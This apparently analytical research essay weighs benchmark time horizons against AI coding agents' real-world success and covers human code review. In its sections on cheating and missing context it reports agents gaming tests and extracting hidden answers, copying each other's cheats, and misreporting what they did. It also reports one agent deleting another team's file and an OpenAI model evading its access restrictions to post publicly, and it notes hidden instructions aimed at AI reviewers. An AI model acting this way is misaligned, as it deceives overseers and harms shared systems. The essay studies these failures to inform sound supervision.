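| Index, best model available (Naam) | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |
| Index, matched models (Naam) | 6 to 7 hours | 33 | 41 |
| METR's new tasks, using the old ratio between horizons | about 5 hours | 25 | 33 |
| METR's older tasks, strongest model | 3.1 hours | 15 | 21 |

The choice of source changes the ratio almost ninefold, but even the last row leaves a gap of 15 or more.

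### Tasks that nobody could have completed

METR knows that many of its tasks are possible because it has timed people completing them. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, use deleted data, or make a mistaken idea work. No agent or person could do these things, however capable they were.

Failures of this kind have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If more than 20% of requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time and would have no 80% horizon at all. Removing the impossible requests from OpenAI's October figures, on the assumption that they are equally common in both time bands, gives:

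| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 25% | 4.8 hours | 58 minutes |

A share of 15% would roughly halve Naam's ratio for OpenAI. The true share is unknown, and excluding uncertain outcomes may already have removed some of these requests.

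METR's merge study shows a similar problem with the 80% threshold. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so the people who wrote them would also have fallen short of 80% on average. A fair comparison between ordinary work and a benchmark needs a human success rate on the same work. METR's study includes one, but Naam's comparison doesn't appear to.

### Could Anthropic be the exception?

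Naam used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company's agents also do much better on ordinary work.

Anthropic would have to be five doublings ahead, or about 18 months at METR's November pace, for its lead alone to close a 33-fold gap. Nothing in public benchmark results suggests a lead that large. The two companies with data are also close to each other, at about 12 and 9 minutes.

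Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, but this figure can't settle whether benchmark success carries over to real work. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, whereas OpenAI's figures count only success without intervention. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generates. An agent could lead a large share of the work and still need someone to correct it on most tasks.

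### Whose hours?

METR's task times come from people new to the code, and its outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. An 80% horizon of 5 hours, measured in outsiders' time, could therefore correspond to 17 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's time.

OpenAI describes its September task lengths only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates were for a colleague who knows the codebase, the 12 minutes observed should be compared with 17 to 60 minutes expected. The gap would then be 1.4-fold to fivefold, and a moderate share of impossible requests could explain the lower end. If the estimates were for a skilled newcomer, this objection doesn't reduce the gap. The 5-to-18-fold range also comes from very few tasks, and other codebases may be easier for an outsider to learn.

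This makes it hard to say how far benchmarks exaggerate agents' underlying ability, but the more practical question for an employer is which of its own jobs agents can do. Suppose the invoice fix would take the programmer who wrote the export 20 minutes and a freelancer three hours. An agent with a three-hour horizon on METR's scale has an even chance of fixing it. A manager who reads that agents can do three-hour jobs will probably picture jobs that take the firm's own staff three hours, which are much harder. For deciding how much supervision experienced staff must provide, the right measure is how long a task would take them, and by that measure the horizon is much shorter than the headline figure.

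### What the gap does to forecast dates

A constant gap delays a forecast by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the gap:

| Size of the gap | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months | 11 months |
| 12-fold | 13 months | 25 months |
| 33-fold | 18 months | 35 months |

On the fast trend, even Naam's ratio for OpenAI would delay a milestone by only a year and a half. So if the gap between benchmark performance and real work stays constant, the claim that benchmarks overstate ability is a weaker argument for lasting supervision than it sounds.

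If the gap is growing, the horizon on ordinary work doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, so the delay between them keeps getting longer. The next table starts from the estimate of 2.2 hours for OpenAI's researchers in October 2026 and shows how long their agents would take to reach three longer 50% horizons.

| Target on ordinary work | Doubling every 3.6 months (constant gap) | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
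|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 15 months | 21 months | 29 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 22 months | 31 months | 44 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 35 months | 49 months | 69 months |

If horizons on benchmarks doubled every 3.6 months and horizons on ordinary work doubled every five months, the gap between them would nearly double each year, from 12-fold now to about 23-fold in October 2027. Benchmark results would become steadily less useful for judging how much supervision people could safely drop.

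There is good evidence that the gap is large, at least when measured by work that someone will accept without further help, but only weak evidence that it is growing. METR's maintainers gave no clear answer, and OpenAI's March and October figures fit doubling times from 3.6 to about seven months. Naam's figures for June to October point to a growing gap, but they depend on the 80% horizon, the measure most sensitive to impossible requests and to changes in what researchers delegate. A forecaster should probably give substantial weight to both a constant gap and a growing one.

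Some of the case for early automation also holds no matter how large the gap between benchmarks and real work is. The AI Futures Project's November forecast depended mainly on how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and an AI lab can benefit from agents that fail at half of their three-hour tasks if its researchers can run several at once and easily discard the failures. In October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. The staff interviewed for the November report said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

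## Which kinds of task still need an expert

OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of one type of work and 25% of another, so an average success rate is little help to a manager deciding which tasks to hand over. Four properties of a task are more useful: whether a program can check the result, whether the agent can find the context it needs, what type of change the task requires, and whether the agent could pass the check without doing the task.

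These properties are only a rough guide. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tries to predict which of METR's tasks will be unusually hard for AI. For each task, the author took the average success rate of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and subtracted the rate that METR's curve predicted from the task's length. The author then tested whether features of the tasks explained the difference, and found the early results unpromising. That may be partly because METR built its suite from tasks that a program can score, so the tasks hardly vary in checkability, which is probably the most important property.

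### Copying a program that already exists

Agents have done their longest jobs where they had a correct answer to copy. In MirrorCode, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR, an agent must design and write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one, without seeing the original's source code or using the web. The agent can run the original, give it commands and read its output.

Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of these jobs in 14 hours for $251. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the model.) Epoch AI and METR believe the same job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial, that labour would cost $12,000 to $102,000, roughly 50 to 400 times as much as the agent. The range is wide because the human time is a guess. Its two ends are 3.1 doublings apart, or 11 months of progress at METR's November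 pace.

Agents produced at least one perfect copy of 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs, and a copy that scored over 99% for another four. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for working with evolutionary trees, in several programming languages for $100 to $400. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

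"At least one perfect copy" is a reasonable standard here, because a user can find the matching copy by running each one against the original. It would be generous for most work, where a user with five attempts can't tell which one is good. A 99% match can still be a poor result. If the invoice firm rebuilt its export and the new version matched the old one for 99% of 1,000 customers, ten would get the wrong invoice.

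Moving an old system to a new programming language is one of the few jobs that come with a complete working answer, and MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can now do much of that work with little intervention. But a perfect copy of the invoice firm's original export would also leave out the last day of the month, and someone who understands invoices would still have to notice the error.

### Improving a score

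Agents have done less well when they had a score to improve but no answer to copy. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. METR used it to try out a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve the score by the same amount. The person is better value than the agent only when the budget is larger than that.

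To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied that each further 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. METR then started agents from the contest's March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. At the contributors' rate, $3,000 of human work would have cut the time by about 1.2%, or one second.

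GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the final versions again. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many useless changes and keeps the fastest result will appear to have found an improvement. If the standard deviation is 0.3 seconds, the fastest of 20 useless changes will on average look more than half a second faster than the starting point. An experienced engineer would rerun the fastest version several times before believing the improvement was real.

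GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would have merged only about 70% of their contributions. METR explains why agents run out of ideas by comparing them to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The picker may fill the first basket faster than someone with a ladder, but won't fill another by spending a second hour at the same tree.

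Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR's setup was probably wasteful. Cheaper experiments would make the agents look better, though METR doubts that the agents would have reached a much faster training time. The measure covers only agents working alone, and a person and an agent working together, with the person supplying an idea whenever the agent stalled, might do better than either alone.

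Agents have already gone further on this task. Clark describes an unreleased OpenAI model that invented a new schedule for the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model being trained) and significantly improved the training time. So I would treat $3,000 as a measurement of models from the first half of 2026, not as a lasting limit.

### Judgement tasks

METR's November judgement tasks, such as designing AI evaluations, had no program to copy or time to beat. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although verbal ratings of such designs had risen from below the bar to borderline within a year.

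Models can improve for a long time without producing anything usable. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that someone who asks each new model for a research idea and rejects every one may conclude that the models haven't improved, even if each idea is closer to acceptable than the last.

Here is an example with invented numbers. METR's staff would use any design they rated at least 7 out of 10, and a model's designs vary around their average rating with a standard deviation of 1:

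| Year | Average rating | Share of designs that staff would use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 16% |
| 3 | 8 | 84% |

The model improves by two points each year, but almost all of the practical benefit comes in the third year. A manager who had seen only the first year's designs would have had no reason to expect this.

It is unknown whether evaluation design will follow such a path, partly because developers have less data to train on. An expert may need hours or months to decide whether an evaluation was worth building.

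The other judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, matters even to people who will never ask an agent about philosophy. If models could grade arguments as well as people do, developers could use those grades to train models, and users could let a model discard weak ideas. Models still did worse than people. METR has been testing this kind of skill since at least September, when its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

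Judgement is also an obstacle, separate from length. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. In MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 could rebuild a program that would take a person at least two weeks, which is a similar length of work, but somebody had already decided what counted as success.

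### Context that nobody wrote down

Developers who work with agents supply some of what the agents lack. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues observed 19 developers using a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The developers resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue in steps did better than those who handed it over all at once, and those who responded actively to the agent's output also did better.

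The developers chose their own way of working, so some of the difference may come from who they were or which issues they worked on. The agents were also from 2025, and newer ones can probably handle larger steps. Still, the result fits METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers complained that assistants didn't know things about the project that nobody had written down.

Clark is more impressed by how much agents can discover for themselves. He argues that MirrorCode shows agents can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, since they worked out what a program did purely by using it. His argument holds for a program that responds to every command, but the invoice firm's agent could run the export any number of times without learning that one customer's accountant relies on the order of the columns.

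Missing context does the most damage when an action is hard to reverse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of prepared files that saves teams from rebuilding the same software. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The testers treated this as cheating, but the deletion did free up space, so a check on disk space would have passed.

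Giving an agent more written context doesn't always solve the problem, because instructions can conflict. The model that improved the NanoGPT time had been told by OpenAI to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub. According to Clark, the model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its access to the outside world, then opened a public pull request. It had done the technical work well and had all the information it needed, but it followed the wrong instruction.

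Someone therefore has to decide in advance what agents that work on shared systems may delete, publish or send, and software has to enforce those limits. Neither step requires a person to watch the agent write code.

### Documentation, features, fixes and performance

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests by coding agents, drawn from the AIDev dataset that Li and colleagues assembled. People accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features. For most types of change, this 16-point gap was larger than the usual difference between agents.

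In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues studied about 33,000 pull requests made by agents. Changes to documentation and to the scripts that build and test a project had high merge rates, while performance improvements and bug fixes had the lowest. Unmerged pull requests tended to change more code, touch more files and fail the project's automated checks.

Agents did poorly on bug fixes even though they trained heavily on them. A bug fix on a benchmark comes with tests and a known solution, but on a live project the agent may misunderstand the report, or the maintainers may prefer to solve the problem elsewhere in the code. Performance work has the same difficulty that METR met with NanoGPT, where a change can look faster by chance.

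Acceptance is a weak proxy for quality, though, because reviewers check some types of change more carefully than others. Suppose agents are equally good at documentation and features, with 35% of their changes faulty in each case. If reviewers catch about half of the faulty documentation changes and nearly all of the faulty features, they will accept about 82% of the documentation changes and 66% of the features, which are the rates Pinna and colleagues found.

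The rates can mislead in other ways:

- A maintainer may close a good pull request because someone else has already fixed the problem.
- A person may rewrite most of a bad one before merging it, and the merge still counts as a success for the agent.
- The owner of a small project may merge an agent's work without reading it.

Maintainers' decisions are also noisy, as METR's merge study showed, and the pull requests in AIDev date from 2025. The task types may well still rank in the same order, but I wouldn't use these percentages to predict how an agent will do today.

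Documentation is probably a good place for a firm to start reducing supervision, mainly because mistakes there are usually easy to correct. The acceptance rate adds little support for this choice. A wrong command in a customer installation guide is an exception, and test suites are unlikely to catch it.

### Passing the check without doing the job

Automatic checks can replace an expert only if passing them means the agent did the work. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

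METR noted that the wording of a prompt can also affect how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a similar effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. A third of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A firm that uses passing tests as its stopping rule, as Anthropic's guide to long runs suggests, should keep some tests where the agent can't reach them.

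The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates understate the problem for someone who relies on tests, because tests remove honest failures and let successful cheats through. If c is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, and s is the share of its honest runs that succeed, then

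share of passing results that are cheats = c / (c + (1 − c)s)

The table assumes that every cheat passes the tests and every honest failure fails them:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheats among passing results, easy jobs (s = 80%) | Cheats among passing results, hard jobs (s = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 5% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10% | 30% |
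| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 68% | 89% |

Even if an agent cheats in only one run out of 25, almost a fifth of its passing results could be fake on jobs it can rarely do honestly. Someone who reviews only a sample of an agent's work should therefore sample the hard jobs most heavily, and be suspicious when the agent suddenly succeeds at something it has failed many times.

The figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Gray Swan's scenarios test for shortcuts, which many everyday jobs may not offer. Some of the behaviour it counts, such as deleting another team's file, isn't aimed at a test. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. That would put the share of fakes between 6% and 30% for hard jobs. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

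Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models mentioned the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

Several agents working together can be worse than one because they can copy each other's cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

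So a firm can't estimate how much cheating to expect by multiplying a single agent's cheating rate by the number of agents it runs. If 100 agents each independently cheat in 1% of jobs, a reviewer can expect about one bad result per 100 jobs. If those agents share their work and one accepted cheat stays in the record, the reviewer could face dozens of bad results. Removing the cheat from the record is probably safer than marking it as rejected.

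### How fast these limits have moved

AI coding assistants have improved fastest at copying existing programs. Clark quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Assistants have also improved at optimization. GPT-5's gains disappeared on retesting, while GPT-5.5's were real but small.

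Some companies' newer models cheat far less than their older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating in June, while its November successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. METR and Gray Swan use different tests, so comparing the two GPT results doesn't give a rate of improvement. Buyers can't assume that a newer or more expensive model cheats less, since xAI's Grok 4.7 still cheated in 50.9% of runs.

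The verbal rating for judgement has changed by one grade in a year. The evidence on missing context and the different types of change comes mostly from 2025 agents and isn't enough to identify a trend.

The table below lists the supervision that seems necessary given each result. These are inferences, because none of the studies randomly assigned people to supervise the same work more or less closely.

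| Kind of work | Supervision it still needs | Evidence | Change in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a program that already works | Someone to decide whether the old behaviour is right, and to test rare cases | MirrorCode, as reported by Clark | Large |
| Improving a measured score | An engineer to repeat the measurements and supply ideas when the agent stalls | METR's expenditure-horizon runs | Clear, but small in absolute terms |
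| Documentation | A reader who knows the product, especially for instructions that customers will follow | Pinna and colleagues | Unknown |
| New features | Direction on what to build, then full review | Pinna and colleagues | Unknown |
| Bug fixes and performance work in an established project | Someone who knows the code to guide the work in steps and review it | Kumar and colleagues; Ehsani and colleagues | Unknown |
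| Changes to shared or public systems | Limits set in advance, and approval before anything irreversible | Build-cache test, as reported by Faisal; OpenAI's NanoGPT incident | Unknown |
| Designing evaluations and choosing measures of success | An expert to direct the work and judge the result | METR's judgement tasks, as reported by Newsroom America; METR on Mythos 5 | From "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar |
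| Anything accepted on automatic tests alone | Tests the agent can't reach, and review of how it passed, most often on hard jobs | Gray Swan; Vaid | Large at some companies |

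## Who reviews the code, and whether agents can take over

Most agent work on established projects still needs human review, and agents give reviewers more to read. Some of the best evidence on how firms cope comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The records cover code changes on GitHub, tickets in the work-tracking system Jira, calendars, and the use of AI tools.

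### More code than finished work

Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted coding agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another waits until September. By summer, the first has gone from 100 pull requests a month to 140, and the second from 100 to 110. The second firm's increase is roughly what the first would have seen without agents, so Chen and Stratton would attribute 30 of the first firm's 40 extra pull requests to agents. This works only if both firms would have grown by the same amount without agents. They find that plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than others, for reasons that may have little to do with growth.

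The version of 14 November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 35.7% more |
| Jira issues resolved | 13.7% more (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | 56.1% longer |
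| Comments per change | 38.6% more |
| Labour spent on coding | 22.7% less |
| Labour spent on review | 43.4% more |

Finished work, as measured by resolved issues, grew about a third as much as code, though this estimate is not settled. The August version of the paper, with data to March, found no significant rise in resolved issues and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The November version, with five more months of data, had a central estimate above 12%. Agents may have improved, or firms may have learned to use them better. The two versions also cover different sets of firms, 718 in August and 655 in November. In August, Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become bigger, by predicting how long each would take an engineer, and found no sign that they had.

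Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern on GitHub, which they attribute to human bottlenecks in reviewing pull requests and launching software. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports their estimate that autonomous agents raise commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The Harvard estimates for code are much smaller, partly because they average over everyone at firms that adopted agents, including people who rarely use them.

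### Why a modest increase can cause a long wait

Suppose the invoice firm has one reviewer, reviews take an hour on average, and pull requests arrive at random. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. A reviewer who is busy 70% of the time has an average T of 1/0.3, or 3.3 hours. If 30% more work arrives, the reviewer is busy 91% of the time and T becomes 1/0.09, or 11.1 hours, about 3.3 times as long. The wait alone, without the hour of review, grows from 2.3 hours to 10.1, or 4.3 times. A reviewer with plenty of slack catches up soon after a busy morning, while one with 9% to spare may still have the backlog the next day.

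Poor drafts make the queue longer because each rejected change comes back for another review. The August data showed 23% more pull requests, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper. If each of those needs exactly one more review, the model gives:

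| Change at the invoice firm | Share of time reviewer is busy | Average time per review, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.3 hours |
| 23% more pull requests | 86% | 7.2 hours |
| 25% sent back instead of 13% | 77% | 4.4 hours |
| Both | 95% | 21 hours |

In the model, the two changes together make each review take more than six times as long, although neither alone would do much more than double the time. At real firms, time to approval rose by only 56%, which is what the model predicts if reviewers go from 70% busy to 81%. Firms evidently absorbed most of the extra load by moving people's time from coding to review.

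Firms can't easily add reviewers. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew that part of the code, which a new employee wouldn't. According to Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed needed the same senior colleague to approve everything, and that colleague had time to do so about once a week.

The delay may also take a while to appear in management reports. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose first quarterly report after adopting an assistant shows more code and more completed tickets. A report six months later shows longer review queues, more incidents, and senior engineers busy repairing code that had looked fine.

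### More pull requests, worse drafts or stricter rules

Reviewers write 38.6% more comments on each change, which volume alone doesn't explain, though it could explain longer waits. Larger pull requests would attract more comments, but Chen and Stratton's August version found no significant change in size, so worse drafts are a likely cause. In Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026), Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, says the share of AI-generated pull requests that get merged fell from 80% to 60%. That is consistent with worse drafts, but some of the fall could have happened even if quality were constant, since a programmer can now ask for three versions and throw two away.

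Other data differ on size. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, another analytics company. In those figures, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, their average pull request was 154% larger, and their reviews took 91% longer. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from other teams in many ways, so the Harvard comparison of firms before and after adoption deserves more weight.

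Stricter rules are harder to assess. The junior engineer's company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would lengthen reviews and increase requests for changes even if agents wrote code as well as people do. It came up in one of 21 interviews, and nobody knows how common such rules are.

Bug reports can partly show whether the code got worse or reviewers got stricter. Stricter review of equally good code should reduce bugs, while worse code with no stricter review should increase them. Reports per developer didn't change significantly, which suggests that worse drafts and more thorough review roughly cancelled out. Woodruff interprets the result this way, and withdrew an earlier claim that most teams rubber-stamp AI code. But he notes that Jira bug counts are very different from outage counts, and that the paper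 has no data on incidents. Jellyfish's customers also pay to measure their engineering, so they may be more disciplined than most firms.

The cause matters for forecasts because better agents would fix poor drafts, but a rule requiring senior approval would last until managers trusted agents enough to repeal it. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

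Before-and-after data can mislead when habits are changing everywhere. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers on open-source projects that adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects with no agent activity. The change therefore isn't clear evidence that people trust agents too much. Some of the comparison projects may have used AI without leaving a trace, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from agents either. Chen and Stratton found that reviews changed in the opposite direction inside firms, where somebody's job may depend on the product working.

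### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should take over most review. Earlier research identified four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can serve each at lower cost. For instance, they can check a change against the full test suite and the history of every function it touches, and write explanations for anyone who needs them. Studies at Microsoft found that human reviewers' comments mostly concern style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors in logic, so human reviewers are easier to match than their reputation suggests.

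He also thinks the usual compromise, in which agents write and people review, will fail. Agents produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with errors that are hard to see, so reviewers approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. People read no faster than before, so the review queue grows as agents improve. Developers at large organizations already spend 10–15% of their working time on review, and feedback often takes more than a day.

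Monperrus's proposal is milder than the paper's title suggests. A different agent would review each agent's code, and people would step in when the reviewing agent was uncertain or a change crossed a risk threshold. People would still have to approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code, where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

The Harvard data support his prediction about queues but not his claim that review becomes a formality, at least among Jellyfish's customers. His evidence that agents are capable enough is also too weak for his conclusion. He cites high SWE-bench scores, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many of the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. He also cites studies showing that AI reviewers write comments that are about as good as those of trained people, but a firm that wants to drop human review needs to know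 which faults the AI reviewers miss.

### Blind spots that agents share

An agent reviewing code may overlook mistakes that it or a similar agent tends to make. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests requiring several agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a merge. He also wants reviewing agents trained to admit when they don't know.

Extra reviewing agents help more when they miss different faults. Suppose agents write code with 100 faults and each reviewing agent catches 80% of them. If the reviewers miss faults independently, 20 remain after the first review and 4 after the second. If all the agents miss the same 15 faults, the first review still leaves 20, but the second leaves just over 15 and a third finds almost nothing more. A person who caught only half of all faults, including half of those 15, would cut the 20 to 10, and so would be more useful than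 a second agent despite being a weaker reviewer overall.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on the assumption that people catch what an AI misses. The experiment tested command approval, which is simpler than code review. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

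The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. They did worse on the cases where a second opinion would have helped, so adding them to the automated check would have raised its catch rate by less than one percentage point.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had little reason to worry about damage. A programmer working on a live customer database would presumably pay more attention. Anthropic also sells the product, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Still, 13.6% is low enough to show that a person clicking "approve" can provide very little protection.

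Jellyfish tried an AI code reviewer called Bugbot on its own engineering team and reported 39% fewer requests for changes and 20% fewer bugs per developer. The engineers who used Bugbot also wrote pull requests 82% smaller than those of non-users, and small changes are easier to get right. The test therefore can't show whether Bugbot finds the same faults as a human reviewer.

An AI reviewer also brings a risk that human reviewers don't, because someone can hide instructions in a comment or variable name telling it to approve the change. Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this. A reviewing agent must also check whether the agent that wrote the code cheated, since some models cheated in over half of Gray Swan's runs.

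### Faults that appear after the merge

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, measured how open-source code changed after projects adopted agents, mostly in 2025. They matched 401 adopters with no earlier sign of AI editing tools to 606 similar projects that hadn't adopted agents, and 117 adopters that had used such tools to 73 others. A program called SonarQube scanned the code for suspicious patterns and scored its cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow.

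| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editing tools | Earlier AI editing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more (not significant) |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer (not significant) |
| Warnings | 18% more | 19% more (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | 35% higher | 43% higher |

In projects that had already used AI editing tools, code became more complex after agents were adopted, with no lasting gain in speed. Agarwal and colleagues controlled for the size of each codebase, so the extra complexity isn't simply a result of having more code. But complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents. Some of the increase may have had another cause, such as a rush to build new features, that also led the projects to try agents.

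These results support better review, but not necessarily human review. Complexity rose even though people ran these projects and could have rejected the changes. If human reviewers rarely object to code that works but is hard to follow, an agent with an explicit limit on complexity might do better. Monperrus would handle the larger design through design documents and separate architecture reviews, because reviewers of single changes seldom consider it. That seems sensible for a new service or database, but complexity can also build up through hundreds of small changes, none of which would prompt an architecture review.

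In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same popular projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' merges, so if 10% of human merges needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. When an agent's merge needed a fix, the same agent wrote it about 70% of the time, but a reviewer who relies on this lets more faults reach users first.

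### Who is responsible

When an automated reviewer approves a harmful change, there may be no obvious person to hold responsible. Monperrus responds that ethical questions should be addressed when software is planned and when it is monitored after release, and that people can still decide the cases that agents flag. This response does not address harmful changes that no agent flags.

Engineers don't agree on who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, and 48% chose the person who requested the change, while 14% chose the person who approved it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

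A firm can hold the requester responsible even when no human reviews the code, because someone always requested the change. But at the invoice firm, the requester might be a salesperson who asked an agent for a new discount option and can't read code. Being responsible gives the salesperson a reason to be careful, but no way to tell whether the change is safe. The firm would need to give them something they can check, such as sample invoices from before and after the change.

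### What people actually check

Human review is still the norm in the LeadDev survey, where 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which catches false alarms but not the faults the tool misses.

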